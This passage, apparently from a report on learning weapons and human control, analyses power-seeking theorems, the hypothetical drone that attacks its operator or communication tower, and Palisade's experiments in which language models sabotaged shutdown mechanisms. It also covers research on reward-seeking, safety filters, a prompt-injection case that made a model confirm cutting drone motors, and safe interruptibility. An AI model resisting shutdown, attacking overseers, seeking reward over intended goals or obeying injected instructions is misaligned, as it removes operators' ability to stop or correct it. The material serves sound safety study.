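The same result holds for scores other than random numbers between 0 and 1. Any four different scores, say 10, 7, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and staying on is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove the general result by swapping scores. Whenever a reward makes shutdown the best choice, swapping shutdown's score with that of A, B or C produces a reward that makes staying on best. They apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where being caught leads to a single "game over" screen and survival leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most rewards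 would therefore favour survival, even rewards unrelated to the game's own score.

The bias depends on the agent looking ahead. Suppose staying on leads first to a waiting room with its own random score, and γ is 0, so the agent counts only the next step. It then compares the waiting room's score with the score for shutdown, so it accepts shutdown half the time.

The theorem covers only optimal policies, in environments with a finite number of situations that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal policies would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Their result concerns keeping options open and does not show that a system would try to take control of an army.

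### From the best policy to a trained one

Training on a hard task almost never finds the optimal policy, as KataGo's defeats by weak opponents show. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-making procedure is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward, can redirect it from one outcome to others. If training produced agents that reached the highest-scoring of the four outcomes by an inefficient route, they would still avoid shutdown in 18 of the 24 orders.

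Engineers don't choose rewards at random, however, and training shapes what an agent learns. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore examines the goals that training leaves open, which are all the rewards under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. For the CoinRun agent, these include rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level.

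They then place the agent in a new situation, where it can accept shutdown or go on to n places that it can visit repeatedly. Training never scored shutdown or these places, so swapping their scores doesn't conflict with anything the agent did in training. Each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training data therefore avoid shutdown, which is again three quarters if n is 3.

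This proof needs several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list:

- The agent has learned a goal at all.
- Training has picked that goal at random from all those that fit.
- The number of situations and actions is finite.
- No score is negative.
- The agent looks far ahead.
- The new situation leads nowhere that the agent visited in training.

Some of the proof's assumptions are doubtful for a weapon. If designers deduct a point for every second of flight to save fuel, a drone may raise its total by ending the flight early. If the simulator includes recall orders, training determines how the drone responds to them, so the proof doesn't apply to recalls like those in training. The drone might still respond differently to an unfamiliar one. Training is also unlikely to pick goals at random, since a network may learn some goals much more easily than others.

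Turner has since criticized his first theorem. He now thinks that optimal policies give a misleading picture of trained systems, and that the 2021 paper wrongly treated the reward as what a trained agent aims for. A trained policy may aim at something else, or at nothing in particular. He thinks the 2022 version is more likely to apply to realistic systems.

### What the counting leaves out

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test the idea. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. In a single choice between two actions, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other. A bias appears when she makes a series of choices. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one. She will probably wait on the first day, because taking the first prize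 is best only if she prefers it to every later one.

This supports the claim that agents tend to keep choices open, but Gallow shows that keeping choices open is different from staying alive. In another game, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of the plans available to her begin with a round of roulette, so if her desires are random, she will usually prefer to play.

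Gallow also finds that Sia will often act to keep her present desires, which could lead her to resist retraining. But Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent might not pursue everything that would be useful to it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This is a good reply for agents with many values, but it is less reassuring about an air-combat policy, whose reward contains only the terms its designers wrote. Heron's agent in the AlphaDogfight contest flew within 100 feet of its opponents because no term in its training discouraged this enough.

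Thorstad's second objection is to how the theorem counts outcomes. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. The theorem then implies that most rewards favour Dreamland. The same change works on the small case. Suppose a grounded drone can roll to any of 12 parking bays, and we count each bay as a separate outcome. With random scores, one of the bays scores highest 12 times in 15, so 80% of rewards favour being grounded.

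If that prediction were true, engineers could solve the shutdown problem by painting the bays. If it is false because any sensible agent would treat the bays as equivalent, then the number of outcomes on each side is a poor guide to behaviour. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, so an agent that scores shutdown highest will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its scores would make it stay on.

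For a specific weapon, the reward its designers chose matters more than the proportion of all possible rewards that would lead to resistance. A munition that circles until it finds a radar and dives into it earns its reward by destroying itself, so it has no general incentive to preserve itself. But it would lose that reward if its crew called it back before the dive, which could give it an incentive to resist recall. The theorems show that ordinary goals can lead to resistance, but they don't give the probability that this munition would resist.

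### The rogue drone that never flew

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of testing AI for the US Air Force, told a story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In the story, according to IoT World Today's *AI Drone May 'Kill' Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission*, a drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missiles, and a human operator gave the final permission to attack. The drone got points for destroying missiles, so when the operator sometimes refused permission, it killed the operator. Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator* recounts that trainers then taught the drone that this was wrong, and it instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

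The society's summary of the talk called this "one simulated test" (quoted in Willison, 2023), and the story spread around the world. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. The "rogue AI drone simulation" was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military, according to the correction in TWZ's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*. The story is therefore not evidence that any drone, real or simulated, has behaved this way.

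It still illustrates how a reward can favour an attack on human control. Suppose ten missile sites are worth 10 points each, the operator vetoes four of them, and the designers subtract 50 points for attacking the operator.

| What the drone does | Sites destroyed | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the vetoes | 6 | 0 | 60 |
| Attacks the operator, then all the sites | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Cuts the link, if it may fire unless vetoed | 10 | 0 | 100 |
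| Cuts the link, if every shot needs approval | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty makes attacking the operator worse than obeying, but it doesn't apply to cutting the link. The designers could add a penalty for attacking the tower, but the drone might then fly somewhere with poor reception. Whether a penalty is large enough also depends on the number of vetoes. If the operator vetoes six sites instead of four, obeying earns 40 points and attacking the operator still earns 50, so the penalty fails when the operator disagrees with the drone most.

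Requiring approval for each shot works better than adding penalties. If the drone may fire unless someone objects, losing contact frees it from every veto. If it needs approval for each shot, it can't earn any more points after losing contact, so it has an incentive to protect the link. This holds only if the drone can't fake an approval or fire without one. The military drawback is that an enemy can stop the drone from firing by jamming the link.

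A drone would learn to attack the tower only if the simulator included the tower, let the drone destroy it, ended the vetoes when it fell and kept counting points afterwards. The drone would also have to hit the tower by chance during training, probably several times, before the updates made this more likely. This could not happen in a simulator containing only aircraft and missile sites, but a more realistic one, perhaps built to teach the drone to obey its operator, could also let it learn to stop the vetoes by destroying the tower.

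### What an agent with only flight controls can do

The combat policies described in public reports have few means of resisting anyone. The policy that Dantas and colleagues trained sets a heading and an airspeed. It can't send a message, copy itself to another computer or change a password. Unless its observations include the operator or the operator's orders, it can't form a representation of them, so its manoeuvres can't depend on what the operator is about to do. On the X-62A, the safety pilots could disengage the AI regardless of what it had learned about dogfighting.

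A short horizon also limits what such a policy can learn. Suppose it chooses ten actions a second and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A reward ten seconds away then counts for 37% of its value, and one a minute away for about 0.24%. Training would hardly ever favour giving up points now to avoid interference next week.

The general theory is also less informative about such agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence contains some truth, but that it predicts behaviour better where agents might gain absolute or near-absolute power. In many other situations, an agent's options can't be clearly ranked by how much power they give. This is usually the case for a policy choosing between a left and a right turn.

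A system with these limits can still learn to resist being stopped. The drone that flew behind hills did so with only flight controls and no representation of an operator. If the recall signal usually came a few seconds after a certain manoeuvre, the drone could learn to avoid that manoeuvre even with a short horizon. But this would be a habit tied to particular terrain or signals. A policy with such a habit could not plan a way round a new shutdown method, and testers could expose the habit by varying the terrain and signals. Designers can also train a system so that it gains nothing by avoiding interruption.

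### Shutdown experiments with language models

General AI models, such as the large language models behind today's AI agents, have much greater means. They read instructions in ordinary language, operate computers and can work on one task for hours. Thorstad doubts that such models would pursue a badly worded goal at any cost, because they understand a great deal about morality and human instructions. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It said it would not and gave sensible reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weaker evidence of how it would behave than its actions during a task.

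In 2025, Palisade Research, an American non-profit organisation, tested whether AI models would resist being shut down during a task. It gave a model a series of simple problems and access to a computer, then warned it partway through that the machine would shut down. The model could let this happen and leave the remaining problems unsolved, or interfere with the shutdown mechanism. The published version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the mechanism to finish the task. In some conditions, a model did so in up to 97% of trials, despite being explicitly told not to interfere.

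Resistance to shutdown differed greatly between models and also depended on the wording of the prompt. The strongest instruction in Palisade's first report, *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, was that the model must allow shutdown and that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer instructions reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. Models were also less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This surprised the researchers, and it would matter to a headquarters, which would naturally put such a rule in the system prompt.

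*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, offered a less alarming explanation. The team examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in Palisade's set-up and concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the team stated clearly in the prompt that complying with shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared in Gemini and in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. The models always complied when there was no unfinished task and the team simply asked them to shut down.

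The two sets of results for OpenAI's models are hard to reconcile, because Palisade had also told the models that shutdown took priority. Small differences in wording may explain the discrepancy. Both groups, however, connect the resistance to an unfinished task. The results are consistent with a model avoiding shutdown because it would prevent the model from finishing its current task. They give little support to the idea that these models want to survive for the sake of surviving. If they did, they should also have resisted when there was nothing left to finish.

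A model that disables its own shutdown keeps running, whether it does so from a general tendency to self-preservation or because it has misunderstood which instruction comes first. The cause matters for the repair, because an army can rewrite unclear instructions far more easily than it can remove such a tendency. It would then have to make sure that no later order made the instructions ambiguous again.

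### Reward-seeking and how it could spread

A model may also learn to pursue a high score for its own sake. Researchers call this reward-seeking, and it is hard to detect. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that a model pursuing the grader's approval behaves the same as one pursuing the intended goal, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

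Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, distinguished reward-seeking from following users' or developers' wishes by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained each version further on artificial documents that taught it that its grader wanted one kind of behaviour and its users or developers wanted another, then measured how often it followed each preference. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often, which suggests that the reinforcement learning had strengthened reward-seeking.

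Later versions might also have been better at applying what they had read in the documents, but this doesn't easily explain a shift towards the grader, because it would presumably have helped them follow the users' wishes too. A more serious limitation is that all the versions came from a single run of a single model. The experiment measured whose preference the model followed and did not test whether it would resist being stopped.

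How reward-seeking affects control depends on the model's goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as a model pursuing high reward in the current episode, meaning its current task. It might resist an interruption that lowered its score, but it would have no reason to prevent its replacement after that task. Redwood Research argues that related motives are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. For example, a model that aimed to remain in use would have a reason to hide its faults from inspectors.

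Reward-seeking could spread because it works in many different tasks. If a model has 1,000 practice runs in one environment, training can reinforce a trick specific to that environment up to 1,000 times. If the same runs are spread evenly over 100 environments, each such trick can be reinforced at most ten times, while the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards can still be reinforced up to 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* finds this effect in a simple mathematical model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at first, enough variety in training can make it dominant.

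So far this is a prediction from a toy model. The increase that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 is consistent with it but doesn't show that variety was the cause. If the prediction is right, military designers face a difficult choice, because varied training is the usual remedy for wrongly learned goals, as the CoinRun experiments showed, but could also make a system more likely to seek reward in general. The benefits of variety should outweigh this risk for a dogfighting policy, which is probably too simple to represent a grader, but it is less clear whether they would for a language model trained on thousands of military tasks.

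Training can also strengthen a trait that does not affect the reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers two ways of completing a task that earn the same reward. If a model initially uses one more often, training has more opportunities to reinforce it, and the initial preference can grow. In this way, an agent with a slight tendency to finish its current step before reading new messages could end up doing so almost always. Its score would not reveal the change unless some of the messages were orders to stop.

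### From the laboratory to a headquarters

Little of this evidence transfers to the policies that fly fighters and small drones. Those policies do not read instructions, so they cannot misunderstand which one takes priority. But the basic mechanism of reinforcement learning does transfer. If avoiding interruption raises the reward during training, training will strengthen that behavior.

| What matters for resistance | Policy that flies an aircraft | General model that plans missions |
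|---|---|---|
| Actions that affect human control | Movement, such as flying out of radio range | Messages, files, passwords and orders to other systems |
| Information about its operators | Usually little or none | Names, roles and orders in plain language |
| Horizon | Seconds or minutes | Hours or longer |
| Training | Usually one kind of task | Many kinds of task |
| Evidence of resistance | Theory and hypothetical examples | Laboratory experiments |

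The evidence would apply much more directly if armed forces let general models plan or command operations. Suppose a model must keep 40 drones supplied and flying for a week. On the third day, an officer orders it to stand down while lawyers review a strike. The order conflicts with an unfinished task, as in Palisade's experiments. The model could obey at once, finish the current flights first, or disregard the order because it ranks the commander who set the task above the officer. It already sends orders to the drones, so it could carry out any of these choices.

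An army could state in advance that an order to stop always comes first, and Google DeepMind's results suggest that this would help a lot. But military orders come from several headquarters, arrive late and sometimes contradict one another. An enemy may also forge them, and could easily disable a model that obeyed every message telling it to stop. The designers would therefore have to teach the model to question some stop orders, and it could then wrongly question a real one.

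Turner's reservations about the theory do not remove this concern. In 2024 he wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that there is no good evidence that future language models will threaten humanity on their own, without being prompted towards a large-scale task. The first danger he lists in the same post is people turning AI into agents and instructing them to complete large-scale projects, and he also worries about misuse by states and the concentration of power in opaque decision-making systems. A model that ran a military campaign could involve all three.

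The two kinds of system can also work together. A general model might choose targets and routes while a narrow policy with a fixed set of manoeuvres flies each drone. The policy would have no tendency to resist, but the drones could still keep flying after a recall order because the general model had not passed it on. Testing only the flying policy would not reveal this problem.

### No documented case in a fielded system

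No public report documents a military system in service that resisted being stopped because of something it had learned. Hamilton's drone was hypothetical. Nobody could have recalled the Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but only because it had no antenna. The Patriot shootings were failures of supervision.

This absence is only weak evidence that such systems are safe. Few weapons in service are known to use reinforcement learning, and those that do probably have fixed policies and narrow controls, so resistance has had few opportunities to appear. Armed forces also keep many incidents secret. If a drone ignored a recall order near the front, its crew would probably blame enemy jamming, often correctly. Unless someone recovered the drone and its records, nobody could check whether training had played a part.

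## Limits enforced from outside the learning system

Nobody can tell by inspecting a neural network whether training has taught it to fly behind hills when it is recalled. Engineers can work around this by placing a second, simpler program, called a safety filter, between the network and the controls. The filter checks each action the network proposes and replaces any that would cross a set limit, regardless of why the network proposed it. Aviation engineers call this technique run-time assurance.

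### How a safety filter decides

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial whose lead author works at AFRL, describe several kinds of filter. A common one repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The learned policy proposes an action, such as flying straight on.
2. The filter predicts where the aircraft would be a moment later if it did this.
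3. From that predicted position, the filter simulates a fallback that people chose in advance, such as a hard turn followed by circling.
4. If the fallback would stay within the limits and end somewhere the aircraft can safely remain, the filter lets the action through.
5. Otherwise it discards the action and flies the fallback immediately.

The fallback still works at step 5 because the previous round of checks established that it would. The filter has to look ahead because an aircraft can be within its limits but already unable to avoid crossing them. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit the wall but cannot brake in time.

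Suppose an aircraft flies at 100 m/s straight at the edge of its permitted area and can accelerate sideways at 20 m/s². The radius of its tightest turn is the speed squared divided by the sideways acceleration:

r = v²/a = 100²/20 = 500 m

At 100 m/s, the aircraft comes 500 m closer to the boundary while turning through a right angle to fly along it. A one-second delay before the turn adds another 100 m, so the filter must act 600 m from the boundary. At 200 m/s, the turn would need 2,000 m and the delay another 200 m, so the filter would have to act at 2,200 m.

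The choice of fallback also affects how much room the aircraft needs. If the filter can only turn left, an aircraft flying parallel to a boundary on its left would have to turn towards the boundary first and need 1,000 m for the turn. Letting the filter choose between left and right solves this, but each extra manoeuvre must also be verified.

A filter that does nothing until 600 m and then turns as hard as possible is abrupt. A gentler design uses a barrier condition. Let h be the safety margin, which for an aircraft pointing straight at the boundary is its distance minus 600 m. The filter then allows only actions for which

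dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and it is negative when the margin shrinks. The function α, which is unrelated to the radio's learning rate, is zero when the margin is zero and rises with it. A large margin may therefore shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all. Among the actions that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy proposed.

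Suppose the designers set α(h) to 0.2h per second. Flying straight at the boundary uses up 100 m of margin per second. Turning at half the maximum rate cuts this loss to 50 m per second, because the turn also reduces the room the aircraft still needs.

| Distance to boundary | Margin h | Fastest permitted loss | Minimum turn while pointing at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 m | 1,000 m | 200 m/s | none |
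| 1,100 m | 500 m | 100 m/s | none |
| 850 m | 250 m | 50 m/s | half the maximum rate |
| 600 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | maximum rate |

This filter starts to intervene at 1,100 m. With α(h) set to h per second, it would start at 700 m and steer more sharply. The guarantee also requires that an action that meets the condition is always available. Here the hardest turn always meets it, because that turn keeps the margin constant. Hobbs and colleagues regard finding a large safe region with this property as the main difficulty for complicated aircraft.

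### Filters that have saved pilots

The best evidence for filters comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which overrides human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. At the third shout Auto GCAS took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

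The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The totals probably differ because they cover different periods and aircraft. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an intact aircraft into the ground, and the laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of these deaths.

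The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that pilots would accept a rescue that began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot warned that a single false rescue would probably make pilots switch the system off. Pilots can do this at any time, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped them trust the system.

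A commander may have good reason to disable the filter around a learned policy, but the policy itself must have no action that does so. If it had one and earned more reward without the filter, training would favour using it.

Barrier conditions have also been used in flight. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a barrier-based filter on the X-62A over five flights and 14 scenarios. As the aircraft approached a limit, the filter gradually blended the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre. It kept the jet within its g-force, altitude and area limits in every scenario, even when the pilot tried to break them.

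On these flights, however, the filter supervised a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a related filter around a neural-network controller, but only in a simulation of the X-62A, where the filter steered the jet away from another aircraft. The agents that flew the real X-62A relied on an older system of safety trips, with two pilots on board. A human pilot who tries to break a limit is a fair test of the filter's arithmetic, because that arithmetic doesn't depend on who or what gives the commands. But a pilot on five flights will try far fewer ways of breaking the limit than a policy does in millions of training steps.

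### A geofence around a language model

Researchers have enforced fixed limits on learned systems flying small drones, although the systems were language models and the drones were civilian. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes commercial language models flying quadcopters at the University of California, Irvine. The models sent commands such as "take off" to a server, which checked each one against fixed limits on height, speed and area before passing it on. The area limit, or geofence, lay just inside the net of an outdoor cage.

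During one real flight, a script commanded the drone to a target 30 m outside the fence. The server rejected the command, and the drone held its position and then landed normally. A safety pilot also held a radio switch that could cut the motors without going through the server or the model, and the team used it on both drones that navigated by GPS.

The team also ran 110 simulated trials in which they told a model to fly to a point 50 km away. The models declined in 48 trials. In the other 62, they issued the command, and the server rejected it every time. When the team flew the same simulated mission through an older server without a geofence, the aircraft left the permitted zone in 9 of 30 trials.

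One safeguard failed because it relied on the model to confirm its own command. Before cutting the motors, the server sent the model a warning and a one-time code to return to confirm the command. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction in the model's input, Grok 4.20, with its reasoning switched off, returned the code and cut the motors in all ten of its trials, though the simulated aircraft was on the ground each time. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend sending such confirmations through a channel the model can't read or write to, such as a button for the operator.

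The results come from mild conditions. The real flights took place in cages at no more than 2 m/s, and Ramos Silva and Burke wrote all the tests themselves. They also found faults in their own safety software, including a height check that could have hidden a breach of the geofence. Commands from any other program connected to the drone would bypass the server, so a filter for a weapon would have to sit on the only path to the weapon's controls.

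### What a filter cannot check

A filter can enforce limits only on things it can measure, such as an aircraft's height, position, speed and time since launch. It can also count shots. It can keep a weapon locked until an operator's digitally signed approval arrives, but it can't check whether the operator had good reason to approve.

No instrument measures whether a person is a civilian or whether a soldier is surrendering, so the filter would need a camera and an image classifier, and would depend on the same kind of uncertain perception as the policy. A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two classifiers each overlook 5% of surrendering soldiers and their errors are independent, both will overlook the same soldier in one case in 400, but this could rise to one in 20 if the same smoke or unusual posture confuses both.

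An area limit gives little protection to people inside the area. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that ten Ukrainian quadcopters, which their maker says attacked Russian positions, had instructions to destroy everything they encountered. A geofence could have kept such drones near the front line, but it would not have stopped them from attacking a medic or a prisoner there.

Measurable limits depend on accurate measurements. A false satellite signal that shifts the drone's measured position by one kilometre in effect shifts the fence by the same distance. The filter's prediction also depends on its model of the aircraft. If damage or a heavy load cuts the sideways acceleration in the boundary example from 20 to 15 m/s², the turn needs 667 m, and an aircraft that relies on the filter to act at 600 m ends up 167 m outside its area. Designers can allow for such errors with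 a larger buffer, but this leaves the policy less usable space.

Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence. If separate programs enforce the two limits, the aircraft may pull up first and so cross the fence. An integrated filter could look for a manoeuvre that respects both limits, but integration adds a lot of cost and time. If the fence follows a national border, someone has to decide beforehand whether saving the aircraft is worth crossing it.

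### When the link is lost

A drone's radio-operated off switch fails when an enemy jams the radio. A digital signature stops the enemy from forging a stop order, but it doesn't ensure that a real one gets through. The drone therefore needs a rule for what to do when it loses radio contact, and people have to choose that rule before launch.

| Rule when the link is lost | Military cost | Main danger |
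|---|---|---|
| Land or return at once | A jammer can end every mission, and the enemy may capture a drone that lands | An unplanned landing among people |
| Fly on but hold fire | Targets escape while the jamming lasts | The drone strays if its navigation is jammed too |
| Fly on and attack | Little, if the target is still there | Nobody can call off an attack when civilians arrive |

Ramos Silva and Burke set their GPS-guided drones to land if they lost the link. This is sensible in a university cage, but on a front line, constant jamming would ground the whole fleet. Commanders there will be tempted to choose the third rule.

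Letting a drone fly on after it loses its link also carries risks. In May 2026 a NATO jet shot down a drone, believed to be Ukrainian, over Estonia. The Estonian foreign minister linked such incidents to Russian jamming, according to Associated Press' *NATO jet shoots down what's believed to be a Ukrainian drone* (2026). DW reports that Ukraine apologised to Estonia and accused Russia of diverting drones on purpose. A week earlier, Latvia's prime minister had resigned in a political crisis over stray drones. These reports don't establish whether the drone over Estonia had lost contact with an operator or only its navigation. If it had lost only its navigation, a geofence using the same satellite signals might not have stopped it.

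The second rule looks like the best compromise for many missions, especially if the filter times the gap since the last valid message and sends the drone home after, say, five minutes. At 30 m/s the drone could fly 9 km in that time, so planners would have to keep anything it must not reach at least that far away or behind a fence that works without satellites. An enemy who learned the setting would know how long to jam. Any legal duty to be able to deactivate a weapon would also have to cover these minutes without contact.

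### Learners that do not learn to avoid interruption

Even with a working link and a reliable switch, people may be unable to recall a drone that has learned to avoid places where the recall signal can reach it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how a system can keep learning while people repeatedly interrupt it, without learning to prevent or seek interruptions.

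"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owners consider the outdoor work more important.

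Their solution has two parts. First, an interruption overrides the robot's action for a while, as if it had chosen to do something else, and does not change the task. Second, the learning rule must not count these forced actions against the situations in which they happen. Q-learning, a standard method, already has this property. It keeps a rating Q for each action a in each situation s and corrects the rating after each step:

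Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

This is the radio's formula, except that the target now also includes the rating of the best action a′ in the next situation s′, whether or not the system takes that action. A related method called Sarsa instead uses the rating of the action the system takes next, which may be forced.

Suppose a drone can cross an open field, where a recall order reaches it half the time, or fly behind a hill, where none does. Crossing the field is worth 10 points if the drone continues its mission and 0 if it goes home. The route behind the hill is worth 8. If we ignore discounting, Q-learning values the field at 10, because it counts only the best action there, so the drone learns to cross the field. Sarsa averages in the forced returns and values the field at 5, so the drone learns to fly behind the hill. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by updating Sarsa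 with the action its own policy would have chosen, rather than the forced one.

They prove that interrupted Q-learning eventually learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The number of situations is finite, and the system can get from any of them to any other.
- The rewards have upper and lower limits.
- The learning rate α shrinks over time, but not too fast.
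- The system tries every action in every situation again and again, without end, while choosing the best-rated action more and more often.
- The switch does not always work at first, but its reliability rises towards 100%.

A weapon breaks several of these assumptions. A crashed drone can't get back to any other situation. A shrinking learning rate suits a stable task, but the radio in the earlier example uses a fixed α so that it can follow an enemy who keeps changing tactics. The last assumption would trouble a commander most, because some interruptions must fail for the system to experience what happens when nobody stops it. Under one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, the switch works 90% of the time after 100 visits to a situation and 99% after 10,000.

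Engineers could train the system entirely in a simulator, where a failed recall harms nobody, then freeze its policy and install a switch that always works. Orseau and Armstrong note that interruptibility is easy to achieve this way but difficult in a system that never stops learning.

The proof also covers tables of ratings, not neural networks. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all methods that adjust a policy directly can be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy-gradient methods, a large family of this kind, as not safely interruptible without modification, although a simple change sometimes helps. The form of the interruption matters too, because a shutdown that ends the reward would give the drone a reason to prefer the hill again.

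*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that designers can add an off switch to any policy, but using it may change what a group of agents learns. For example, if an operator recalls one drone from a team, the others may score lower and learn to avoid whatever preceded the recall.

The theorem still answers part of the worry about incentives to resist shutdown. A learner can improve at its task without learning to avoid being shut down, and Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker version of this even for an idealised agent too powerful for any computer to run. But they assume that the designers have written a correct reward, and problems often begin with an incorrect one.

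### Does learning inside a fixed filter preserve control?

The case for letting a weapon learn during use inside a fixed filter is that its limits don't depend on what it learns. Hobbs and colleagues stress that engineers don't have to re-verify the filter when the system it supervises changes. If a policy changed 180 times during a half-hour review, the same boundary would hold for all 180 versions. Somebody also understands that boundary and can answer for it. Experiments suggest that a policy can learn well under such limits. In simulations reported in *FAITH* (2026), a policy trained through a frozen filter reached a safety score of 100% in one task. Policies trained without the filter's corrections performed their tasks less well.

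Reward alone is a poor substitute for a filter. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the reward also encouraged stability, but removing the filter still roughly tripled one measure of how far a simulated quadrotor strayed.

One objection is that a policy may come to rely on the filter. For example, it could learn to fly at the boundary at full speed because the filter always turns the aircraft round in time. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents with several kinds of filter or none, and tested them with the filter on and off. They conclude that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence. A dependent policy is most dangerous when the filter fails or someone turns it off. It also relies on the filter's model of the aircraft on every flight, so an error of 167 m that a cautious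 pilot would never discover causes regular breaches. Hobbs and colleagues themselves warn that a filter does not remove the need for some confidence in the system it supervises.

A more basic objection is that the filter does not restrict what the policy learns inside the limits. A drone could begin the day attacking only armoured vehicles and, after a few hundred updates, also attack tractors, without leaving its area or exceeding its shot limit. The filter would report no violation, even though the commander approved the area on the understanding that the drone would attack armoured vehicles there.

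A fixed filter therefore preserves control over whatever it measures, which is enough when those measurements cover the harm that people want to prevent. It is likely to be enough for a radio that learns which of its permitted channels to use, provided the filter also limits the radio's power. It may also be enough for an interceptor that learns better manoeuvres against targets a person has already approved. It is not enough for a drone that learns during use whom to attack in a town, because the most important limit there is on whom the drone may attack, and no filter can yet measure that.

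## Testing and approving a system that keeps changing

No safety filter can yet enforce a rule about whom a weapon may attack, so armed forces have to find out before a mission whether a learned policy follows that rule. Engineers test the system, and officials and lawyers use the results to decide whether to approve it. The tests provide direct evidence only about the version the engineers tested.

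### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails in a share p of its missions. The chance that it completes n independent test missions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers have seen no failures, they can ask how high p could be before such a clean record becomes implausible. They usually draw the line where the chance of a clean record falls to 5%, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

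This value is the 95% upper bound. The system may fail much less often, but the clean record can't show that it does.

| Test missions without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

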